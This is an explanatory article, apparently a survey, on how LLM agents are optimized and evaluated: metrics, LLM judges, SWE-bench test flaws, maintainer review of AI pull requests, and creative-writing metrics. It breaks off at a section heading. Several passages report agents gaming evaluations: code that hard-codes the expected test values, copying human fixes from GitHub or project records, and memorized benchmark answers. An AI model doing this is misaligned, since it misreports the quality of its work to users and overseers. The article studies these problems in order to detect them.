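# Numerical metrics and judgement-based evaluation in optimizing LLM agents for open-ended tasks

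## What is being optimized, and what kinds of evaluation can guide it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which is called its prompt. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. A coding agent, for instance, reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and edits again. Developers at first improved agents by hand, rewording a prompt and watching what changed. A program can now do much of this work by varying the agent and keeping the variants that do better, which requires a way to evaluate them. Arithmetic answers can be checked against an answer key, but there is no answer key for an app or a short story, so developers have to choose between a score computed by fixed code, which captures part of what people want,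 and the judgement of a person or another language model.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and Σ is the scaffold, everything around the model that makes it an agent. The scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. In a coding agent, the prompt might tell the model to always run the tests before finishing, the memory might hold notes on earlier bugs, and the tools would include a command for searching files. The control logic is the ordinary program code that connects these parts, for example by sending a failed patch back to the model for another try.

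An optimizer can change the model's weights or any part of the scaffold around it. Changing the weights requires training the model, often by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to raise a numerical reward. Training is slow and expensive, and its effects spread across many tasks. Edits to the scaffold are quicker and easier to undo. The evaluation covers both, whichever one changes. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a score for "an agent" is a score for the model and the scaffold working together.

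### The optimization loop

An automatic optimizer repeatedly proposes a change to the agent, runs the changed agent on some tasks, evaluates the results, and then keeps or revises the change. Suppose an agent answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia, and gets 24 of 50 practice questions right. The optimizer adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to search for each person in the question separately. It runs the agent on the same 50 questions, and a few lines of code compare the answers with the answer key. The count rises to 29, so the optimizer keeps the new line. If the count had dropped to 22, the optimizer would have restored the old prompt and tried a different line.

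The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran a loop of this kind in his 2026 project autoresearch, in which an agent tried to improve a script for training a small language model. The explainer *karpathy/autoresearch* describes how the agent edits the script, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and computes validation bits per byte, a single number that measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on. The agent keeps the edit if the number falls and reverts it otherwise, so no person has to assess each experiment. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes.

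All the information about quality enters this loop at the evaluation step. The other steps would run just as smoothly on a worthless score.

### Search over a metric

Many tasks seem to have no such number. In *Symbolic Learning Enables Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhou, Ou and colleagues (2024) argued that search algorithms work mainly when developers can express the metric in equations and code, and that they cannot do this for most real tasks, such as software development and creative writing. They proposed an optimizer that works from written criticism and compared it with DSPy, an open-source toolkit that improves LLM programs by search. They tested DSPy on question answering, competition mathematics and short programming problems, but left it out of the comparison on the two open-ended tasks as "not applicable".

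*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that takes a metric, a few training inputs, and a program containing one or more calls to a language model. In a basic version of the search, the compiler runs the program on the training inputs and records the input and output of every model call. It scores each final result with the metric, discards the runs that fail, and keeps the successful ones as worked examples to paste into the prompts. It then draws different sets of these examples at random, builds a version of the program from each set, scores every version on validation questions, and returns the version with the highest average. The search looks for p* = argmax f(p), where p is a candidate set of prompts and f(p) is the average score of the program that uses them.

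Two rounds of this raised a one-step GPT-3.5 program's test-set accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 25.2% to 61.7%, without any human-written examples of reasoning. Such a compilation needs a few thousand runs of the program and takes minutes to tens of minutes.

Here the metric filters examples and ranks versions, and neither task depends on how it arrives at its score. The *Metrics and evaluation* page of DSPy's current documentation defines a metric as any function that takes the expected answer and the program's output and returns a score, and says that the function may itself call a language model. Khattab and colleagues already wrote in 2023 that a metric can be an entire DSPy program, and they encouraged developers to use one where string matching is too crude, for instance to check whether an answer is supported by the passages the program retrieved.

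A worked example in DSPy's *Metrics* scores tweets that answer a question. Fixed code checks that the tweet has at most 280 characters. An LLM judge then gives yes-or-no answers on whether the tweet contains the right answer and whether it is engaging. A tweet that is too long or wrong scores 0, a correct but dull one scores 0.5, and a correct and engaging one scores 1. When the compiler filters examples, only tweets with the full score pass. The search can therefore run without an equation for "engaging".

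DSPy also includes ready-made judges, such as SemanticF1 for long answers. A language model compares the answer with a reference answer and estimates precision P, roughly how much of the answer the reference supports, and recall R, how much of the reference the answer covers. Code then combines them as F1 = 2PR/(P + R). An answer with P = 0.9 and R = 0.5 gets 0.64, just under the default threshold of 0.66 for passing during optimization. DSPy's guide to its optimizers uses this judge in an example for long outputs and refers to a tutorial in which optimization raised the score of a question-answering system for StackExchange forums from 53% to 61%. SemanticF1 needs a reference answer, though, so it only partly solves the problem of evaluating the short story.

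The label "not applicable" is therefore mistaken if it means that DSPy could not have run. Zhou and colleagues had the kind of scores it needed, one from GPT-4 for each piece of creative writing and a mark from 1 to 4 for each piece of software. Their own optimizer undoes an edit when a language model's evaluation of the result gets worse. Two narrower parts of their argument still hold. A bare score carries no information about why a result was poor, and DSPy, as they described it, could not add steps to an agent or write new tools for it. Whether a search guided by a judge's score is worth running also depends on the quality of the judge.

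*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly selects the best of a population of candidates and varies them, with an LLM judge in place of the usual coded score. One model first breaks a request into separate requirements, so that "Is this chart good?" becomes questions such as "Is the chart a scatter plot?" and "Does the title exist?" The judge answers yes or no to each, code averages the answers, and the better half of the population become parents for the next round. On DevAI, a set of software-development tasks, the system met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for its strongest rival. This is good evidence that a judge's verdicts can guide a search, but weaker evidence that the results are of high quality, because the person or model that wrote the requirements may have missed some, and on two of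 the other benchmarks the judge also supplied the final scores.

### Who evaluates, and in what form

Evaluation methods differ in who or what evaluates (fixed code, a person or a model) and in the form of the signal (a number, a preference between two results, or text). Any of these evaluators can produce any of these signals, so the phrase "numbers versus judgement" conflates two separate distinctions.

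| Evaluator | Number | Preference | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | The share of tests that a program passes | Of two programs that pass, the one that runs faster | A compiler's error message |
| Person | An editor's mark out of ten for a story | Readers' choice between two drafts | A maintainer's comments on a proposed code change |
| Language model | A SemanticF1 score | A judge's choice of the better of two essays | A judge's note that a chart lacks a title |

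A judge's score is a number, so code can average it, rank candidates by it and pass it to any search algorithm. A compiler's error message is text, but producing it involves no judgement. People who contrast numbers with judgement usually have the other two corners of this table in mind, the test suite at the top left and the written critique at the bottom right.

The choice of evaluator mostly affects cost and how much developers can trust the results. Anthropic describes code-based evaluation as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle, because it can reject a valid solution that does not match the expected pattern. A model used as an evaluator can handle free-form work, but its results may change from one run to the next, and developers need to calibrate it against human judgement. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

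The form of the signal affects what an optimizer can do next. Scores can rank any number of candidates, whereas a preference ranks only two, so ranking many candidates takes many comparisons. A written critique can locate a fault, but two critiques alone don't determine which version to keep. Some forms can be converted into others (two scores yield a preference, and a threshold turns a score into a pass or a fail), but each of these conversions discards information. An optimizer can also use two forms at once. The metric for GEPA, one of DSPy's newer optimizers, can return both a score and a comment. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, GEPA uses the score to pick the winning version and passes the comment to the language model that drafts the next edit. If the metric returns only a number, that model gets little more than a line stating the score.

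### Proxy scores and Goodhart's law

An optimizer raises whatever its evaluator measures, and this proxy score may differ from the quality that people care about. Karpathy's five-minute figure for a small model was a proxy for a more useful goal, training bigger models faster. In that case the gain carried over to a larger model, which Fortune reported trained 11% faster when Karpathy applied the 20 changes to it. A proxy can also undervalue good work. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to deal with a flight booking and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The customer got a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test's criteria counted it as a failure.

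Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. Part of the reason is statistical. A proxy score S is the sum of quality Q and error E, so an optimizer that keeps the highest-scoring of hundreds of candidates favours lucky error as well as high quality. If Q and E are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the winner's lead over the mean score is error, and that share stays the same as more candidates widen the lead.

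The other part of the reason is that an optimizer changes how the agent works rather than just choosing from a fixed set of options, so it can find kinds of work that score well for reasons unrelated to quality. The DSPy experiments on arithmetic include a harmless example. The metric read only the final number in the answer and did not penalize long answers, so the compiled prompts let the model do its reasoning inside the answer field. This loophole helped, but a developer who wanted only a number in that field would have got a paragraph even as the score rose. Judges are no safer than code in this respect. Ren and colleagues warn that a self-improving agent may over-optimize to a judge's hidden biases.

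### Open-ended by degrees

How much a proxy leaves out depends on the task. Open-ended tasks have many acceptable results and no answer key that settles which is best, but they are open-ended to varying degrees. Anthropic considers a test task well made if two experts working separately would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict, and this criterion can also be used to gauge how open-ended a task is. The experts would always agree on a sum and mostly agree on a bug fix, though they might argue over style. Anthropic acknowledges that they may well disagree on whether a research report is comprehensive, and two editors reading the same short story may disagree about nearly everything. Anthropic advises refining a task until the experts could agree, but this works badly for fiction, because a brief tight enough to guarantee agreement leaves out most of what people want from a story.

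Most tasks are only partly open-ended. In a writing task that Zhou and colleagues used, the agent received four random sentences and had to write a coherent four-paragraph passage, with each paragraph ending in one of them. A line of code can check the endings but not the coherence. On their scale for software, a program scores 1 if it fails to run, 2 if it runs, 3 if it follows the expected workflow, and 4 if it matches expectations completely. A script can tell a 1 from a 2, but telling a 3 from a 4 requires knowing what the user expected.

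## What do test suites miss in software development?

Software is easier to check than most open-ended work because a function either returns the right value or doesn't. Developers check this with unit tests, short pieces of code that call part of a program and compare the result with an expected value. A collection of these tests is a test suite, and many benchmarks for coding agents count a code change as correct if it passes the whole suite.

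### How tests score a code change

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem begins with an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature, that somebody resolved with a pull request. A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review before they accept, or "merge", it. The agent receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix, then edits the code.

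A script then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* calls them FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the human's fix is in place, so they check whether the agent has resolved the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the human's fix, so a failure there means that the agent has broken something else. If F and P are the two sets and c is the agent's change, then

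solved(c) = 1 if c passes every test in F and in P, and 0 otherwise.

An agent's score is the average over all problems. Problems earn no partial credit, so if F has 3 tests and P has 40, a change that passes 42 of the 43 scores 0.

A test-suite score is as fast, cheap and reproducible as other code-based evaluation. It leaves little room for dispute, and agent developers don't have to write the tests themselves. But the people who wrote the tests wanted to confirm that one particular fix worked correctly, and they left the rest of the assessment to whoever reviewed the pull request.

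### Passing code under review

In August 2025, the nonprofit AI evaluator METR published a *Research Update* that scored one agent's work both by tests and by hand. The agent worked on 18 issues from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of about 8 million lines, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool of about 100,000 lines. Each issue had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not see the maintainers' tests. Its success rate on them was 38% (±19 percentage points).

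The researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and asked of each whether the project could merge it without substantial further work. The answer was no in all 15 cases. They recorded five types of failure:

| Type of failure | Among the 11 changes that failed the tests | Among the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
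| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Linting, formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

(A linter is a program that flags suspicious or badly formatted code without running it.) The two columns differ sharply in the first row, which describes roughly what the tests measure. They hardly differ in the other four rows, so passing the tests was a poor indicator of whether the agent had documented its code or written it well. However, the last column covers only four changes, so a single change moves a figure by 25 percentage points.

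One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji. The agent's version opens with three checks on the types of its arguments that the maintainer's version does without. It also counts characters by adding one to the number of breaks between them, then checks whether the count is zero, which it can never be. This check doesn't affect what the function returns, so no test that compares outputs can detect it, but a reviewer would want it removed.

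The agent's work was better than "none of 15" makes it sound. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the test-passing changes mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took, though it calls these estimates very rough. Both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards than most software has to meet, and the agent used a basic scaffold. The reviewers were METR researchers, who do not decide what these projects accept.

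### What maintainers would merge

For a larger follow-up in March 2026, the researchers recruited reviewers who do make such decisions. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. These covered 95 of the benchmark's problems and came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

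Reviewers can be inconsistent or fussy, so the researchers mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. A change that had once been good enough therefore had about one chance in three of being turned away, and it would be unfair to hold AI-written changes to a standard of 100%. The researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

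adjusted merge rate = raw merge rate / 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%.

After adjustment for noise in the maintainers' decisions, merge rates were still about 24 points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. Even with it, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

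The division is valid only if every rejection of a human change was bad luck and no poor change was accepted by good luck. If some poor AI changes were accepted that way, the true gap is wider than 24 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the old human changes and accepted them for that reason, which would make the true gap narrower. A separate check suggests that fussiness over final details does not explain the result. The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being mergeable, and the human changes averaged about 90%. When the researchers counted any change rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

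Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other rejected changes broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue at all, which a test suite is supposed to catch. The reasons for rejection also differed between models. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected most of the additional passing changes for code quality, so the share they would merge hardly rose.

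The result does not show that these models were incapable of mergeable work, because the agents had one attempt each and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. The maintainers had no automatic checks to consult, which made the review harder than normal, but they were told to overlook missing tests, which made it easier. The evidence that merge rates rose more slowly than test scores is weak. The difference in growth was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best of their time, it shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

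### Results for newer models

The most recent model in that experiment dates from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark to test whether maintainers would merge an agent's changes. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its 150 tasks. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the merge criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. A change scores 0 if it violates any criterion that would block a merge. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the remaining criteria, such as readability, that it meets. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks.

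Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that, by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on version 1.1 of the benchmark and 45.5% on the new version, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% on the new version. Subtracting these scores from a test score would not give a valid updated gap, because the tasks are deliberately hard and a low score may come from incorrect code. The scores do show that current models fall well short of what maintainers ask for on such tasks.

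*SecProbe* (2026) had agents repair 353 software vulnerabilities and ran tests on the repairs. An expert then reviewed 41 repairs on which two automated ratings disagreed strongly. Of the 100 repairs that passed the tests, the expert judged 8 incomplete, meaning that an attacker might still have a way in that the tests did not try. Because the expert saw only disputed repairs, 8 is probably a minimum. This is far below the half that the maintainers rejected, but the expert judged only whether a repair closed the vulnerability, and a repair can do that and still be too poorly written to merge.

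The difference between checkable and less checkable work also appears outside benchmarks of this kind. METR returned to it in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented results on public models. One task was to design a new evaluation for AI, which METR's staff then assessed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the article, newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

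EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete work given to them by its own employees. In October 2026, agents working without help finished an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Agents are therefore improving quickly at less checkable work too. None of these results repeats the blind review with 2026 models, so they don't show how much of the 24 points remains.

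### Faulty, leaked and gamed tests

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82 problems, equal to 16% of the whole benchmark.

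The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required one particular implementation. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before any test runs. Another 18.8% had tests for behavior that the issue did not request. For instance, one human pull request fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them, so an agent that fixes only the described bug fails.

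OpenAI counted tests that could reject a valid solution, while the March 2026 follow-up counted valid solutions that the tests had actually rejected. The follow-up's maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because an agent can easily get a problem wrong that also has a bad test. OpenAI had also deliberately picked the problems most likely to have bad tests.

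The second reason for abandoning the benchmark was leakage, since the benchmark's problems and solutions are public and models train on public code. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue did not call for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter, so the flawed test gave an advantage to a model that had memorized the answer.

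OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests are so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and OpenAI's agent-assisted review chose them in 4.1%. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed a third of the broken ones even if it solved every sound one. Weak tests account for some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memorized solutions must account for the rest.

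An agent can also find the solution while it works. In several of METR's runs in 2025, the agent found the human's pull request on GitHub, and the researchers excluded those runs. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that Cognition now scores a run zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution. An agent that can read the tests can also write code that returns the expected values for the tested inputs and does nothing useful for any others.

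Hiding the tests from the agent prevents that last trick within a single run, and METR confirmed that it did not occur in the pull requests it reviewed. Hiding them is a weaker defence in an optimization loop, because an optimizer that tries hundreds of prompts and keeps those with the highest test scores gathers information about the tests even though no agent reads them. Suppose one version of the prompt tells the agent to add extra parameters whenever the issue is vague. If this happens to satisfy a few overly specific tests, the optimizer will keep it, and the agent will then add unwanted parameters to all its users' code.

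### Would more metrics close the gap?

Developers already have fixed metrics for much of what tests leave out. Some of them plainly carry information about what maintainers accept. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites a study of 33,000 agent-written pull requests on GitHub in which the unmerged ones made larger changes and failed automated checks more often. They also met with rejection for social and organizational reasons, which a metric computed from the code would not capture. For faults in the code itself, the reasons that METR's reviewers and the maintainers gave can be matched with the metric most likely to catch each one:

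| Reason for rejection | Fixed metric that could catch it | What the metric would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The change does not do what the issue asks | More tests, with more varied inputs | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| It breaks other code | The project's whole test suite | Behaviour that the suite does not cover |
| It has too few tests | Coverage, the share of lines that run during testing | Whether the tests check the results |
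| Documentation is missing | A check that every function has a description | Whether the description is correct and useful |
| Formatting or types are wrong | A linter and a type checker | Very little |
| The code is verbose, brittle or hard to read | Complexity and size of the change | Whether the design suits the project |

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this would help. All 15 of its pull requests had at least three of the five types of failure, so a perfect linter and a perfect measure of test coverage would together have made none of them mergeable. If a third metric caught every documentation fault and the agent repaired everything the three metrics flagged, the 11 changes that failed the tests would still have had wrong core functionality. Of the four that passed, one had a fault in its core functionality and two had other quality problems, which leaves one or two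 that a project could merge. That is a real gain over none, and most of it would take little effort. Most of the remaining problems are in the last row of the table.

Linters do well because the projects have already written their formatting rules as code. Coverage is easier to game, because a test that calls a function and ignores the result raises coverage as much as a test that checks the result. FrontierCode includes a better check, which runs the agent's new tests on the old, unrepaired code and requires them to fail. Tests that pass on the old code cannot be testing the repair. This fixed metric catches tests that ignore the result, which coverage does not, although an agent could still satisfy it by testing one trivial case.

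Reviewers dislike edits that are unrelated to the issue, but the size of a change is an imprecise measure of them. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) found that Claude Opus solved tasks with larger changes than the human reference on one benchmark and smaller ones on another. It recommends using size only to select changes for review, because a long explicit solution may be easier to understand than a short intricate one. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tested a more precise method on 6,724 agent-written changes. It undid each edit separately and removed the edit if the agent's own tests still passed. This removed 70% of the unneeded edits, but only 57.5% of the edits it removed were unneeded. Another 23% of the unneeded edits remained because the agent had written tests that depended on them.

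Complexity metrics usually count branches, so they can miss brittle code that has none. In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and route all of a program's warnings through it. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so tests of the program's output pass, and the number of branches is also the same. The maintainer's objection is that if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, only the first line of each long warning will go to the new place.

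Now that a maintainer has described this fault, a few lines of code could search for it. Many quality metrics begin as complaints made often enough that somebody automated them. But maintainers cannot list in advance everything they would object to, and an optimizer working against a fixed set of metrics will remove the listed faults while remaining free to produce others. For this part of the assessment, FrontierCode uses a language model instead of fixed code to review the change against the maintainer's written criteria.

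Speed is the metric for which measurement works better than review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) timed 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Of these, 18 delivered the improvement, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the slow code, so they had not checked speed. Tests of correct output would pass on both versions, since the slow code also gave correct answers. The maintainers had read and approved these changes, but they would have learned more by timing them on a realistic workload.

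## Why is there no reliable formula for good creative writing?

Timing a program shows whether a code change made it faster. Researchers would like a similarly simple measure for stories and have tried dozens of fixed metrics, many of them first used for other language tasks such as translation.

### What the metrics compute

BLEU and ROUGE compare a new text with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures the share of the new text's word sequences that also occur in the reference, and it penalizes texts that are too short. ROUGE comes from summarization. One version, ROUGE-1 recall, measures the share of the reference's words that also occur in the new text.

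Suppose the reference is "The old man closed the shop. Nobody came to say goodbye." Another writer, given the same premise, writes "Grandfather pulled down the shutter for the last time. The street went on with its lunch." The second version contains only two of the reference's 11 words, both of them "the", and scores 0.18. A scrambled version, "Nobody closed the old man. The shop came to say goodbye", contains all 11 and scores a perfect 1. It would also score well on BLEU, because 7 of its 10 word pairs occur in the reference. Overlap is a reasonable guide in translation, where good versions of a sentence tend to be similar, but two good stories may have almost no wording in common.

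Perplexity needs no reference. It measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If the text has N tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gives each token tᵢ a probability based on the tokens before it, then

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Some researchers treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency, while others treat high perplexity as a sign of originality. Rewarding low perplexity ranks the cliché "Her heart skipped a beat. Time stood still" above the nonsensical "Her heart skipped a lamppost. Time stood cutlery", and rewarding high perplexity reverses the order.

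The Creativity Index measures how original a text's phrases are. For a given length L, it finds the share of the text's words that are not part of any sequence of L or more words also found in a huge collection of web text. It then adds up these shares for several values of L, typically 5 to 12.

Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "He knocked. Nobody came, so he knocked, and knocked, and nobody came" has 12 words, of which 6 are different, so it scores 0.5, although the repetition makes the reader feel the wait. The nonsensical "Purple committees devour Tuesday's ambient porridge. Sincerely, gravel negotiates eleven velvet misunderstandings" scores 1. The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because words recur. A corrected version therefore divides the number of different words by the number expected if the same quantity of words were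 drawn at random from the vocabulary. This version still scores the nonsense higher, because both examples have 12 words and are therefore divided by the same number.

Code can also check explicit constraints, such as a word limit or a required character. If a brief asks for two sentences that mention a lighthouse and end with "home", then "There is a lighthouse. I am home" passes. "Every night he lit the lamp for a ship that sank in March. His wife still laid three places" fails because it does neither. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) distinguishes reliability, getting the same result each time, from validity, measuring the right thing. Its example is a ten-word spelling test, which any two markers would score alike but which captures only a small part of writing ability. Constraint checks are similarly reliable but limited. They are worth running, since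 an agent that ignores the word limit has failed the brief, but they can't distinguish a good story from a bad one when both meet the constraints.

### How well the metrics match readers' ratings

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) tested 72 metrics on 1,056 stories. Ten systems, including GPT-2, each wrote one story for each of 96 prompts, and people wrote the rest. Three crowd workers rated every story for relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. Among stories for the same prompt, most metrics correlated weakly (below 0.3) or moderately (0.3 to 0.5) with the ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The best predictor of surprise was a simple word statistic, with a correlation of 0.33.

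The metrics were better at ranking whole systems by their average score over all the stories, with most correlations between 0.4 and 0.7. This is encouraging because an optimizer also compares averages. However, for four of the six criteria, the correlations fell as the researchers removed the weakest systems, and recovered only when few systems were left. This matters because an optimizer often has to choose between two versions of an agent that differ by a single edit, a much finer distinction than between a good system and a poor one.

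Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with newer models. In their study, 115 people rated 100 stories from a Reddit forum and 100 from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 11 qualities. Most correlations between metrics and ratings fell between −0.2 and 0.2, and the Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity. The highest positive correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive sentence structure and how elaborate readers found a story, so an optimizer that pursued it would produce monotonous grammar.

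Noisy ratings partly explain the low correlations. Each story in that experiment had only about 2.2 ratings. Chhun and colleagues estimated the reliability of their three-reader averages, which is roughly the share of the variation that comes from the stories rather than from who happened to read them. It ranged from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity. Noise limits any correlation with the ratings to about the square root of their reliability, so even a perfect measure of surprise would reach only √0.28 ≈ 0.53. Compared with that limit, 0.33 is a better result than it first appears. The same correction would raise the Creativity Index's correlation from 0.07 to only 0.13, which is still weak.

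The index looked more promising in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where it averaged 0.72 for human narratives and 0.53 for narratives by language models. But the researchers had labelled all the human narratives creative and all the others uncreative, so a detector of machine-written text would have passed the same test. Readers in Tutone and colleagues' experiment rated human and machine stories about equally creative (3.16 and 3.27 out of 5). Perplexity failed even to separate the human narratives from the machine ones, with averages of 7.0 and 7.4 and a spread of about 4 within each group.

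*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined single expressions instead of whole stories. Twenty-six professional writers judged whether each expression made sense, suited its context and seemed original, and it counted as creative if it did all three. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty, measured against the models' training text, roughly doubled the odds that a writer would find an expression creative. The writers still judged the most novel quarter of expressions not creative 91% of the time, but a high rate was to be expected because they considered only 7% of all the expressions original.

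A writer judged a human author's line, "Even when you're here, you're not here", to be creative, although its wording was among the least novel. GPT-5's phrase about "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" was among the most novel, but a writer judged that it didn't suit its context. In passages by two open models, more novel expressions were less likely to suit their context, which was not true of the human passages. Rewarding such a model for novelty alone could therefore make its writing worse.

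### Measuring "slop"

Bad writing might be easier to define than good writing. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts in fields such as language technology, writing and philosophy to define "slop", the popular term for low-quality AI-generated text. They sorted the answers into seven kinds of fault:

| Theme | Fault | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
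| Information utility | Density | Many words that convey little |
| | Relevance | Content that does not serve the task |
| Information quality | Factuality | False or misleading claims |
| | Bias | One-sidedness, or no point of view where the text needs one |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns |
| | Coherence | Poor organization, or ideas that do not follow |
| | Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language, or the wrong voice |

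Three copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, then read news articles and short answers to search queries, but no fiction. They judged whether each text was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages. Their highlights overlapped fairly well, with scores of 0.64 to 0.80 out of 1, although one editor highlighted more than three times as many passages as another, which makes overlap more likely. They hardly agreed on whether a text was slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. A statistic better suited to uneven labels gave 0.07 to 0.21.

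The editors seem to have noticed many of the same faults but weighed them differently. On news articles, one editor's verdicts were related to density, relevance, factuality and bias, while another's were related only to density.

The researchers also tried to predict the editors' verdicts from automatic metrics. The most successful set described grammar, such as how deeply clauses are nested, and reached an AUROC of 0.64 with one statistical method and 0.68 with another. AUROC is the probability that a text labelled "slop" gets a higher score than a text without that label, so guessing at random would achieve 0.5. Three of the five faults that the researchers counted as significant predictors had no reliable metric. Language models that received the editors' guide agreed with the editors no better than chance. A formula could hardly have done well here, because the editors agreed so little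 with one another.

### How far human readers agree

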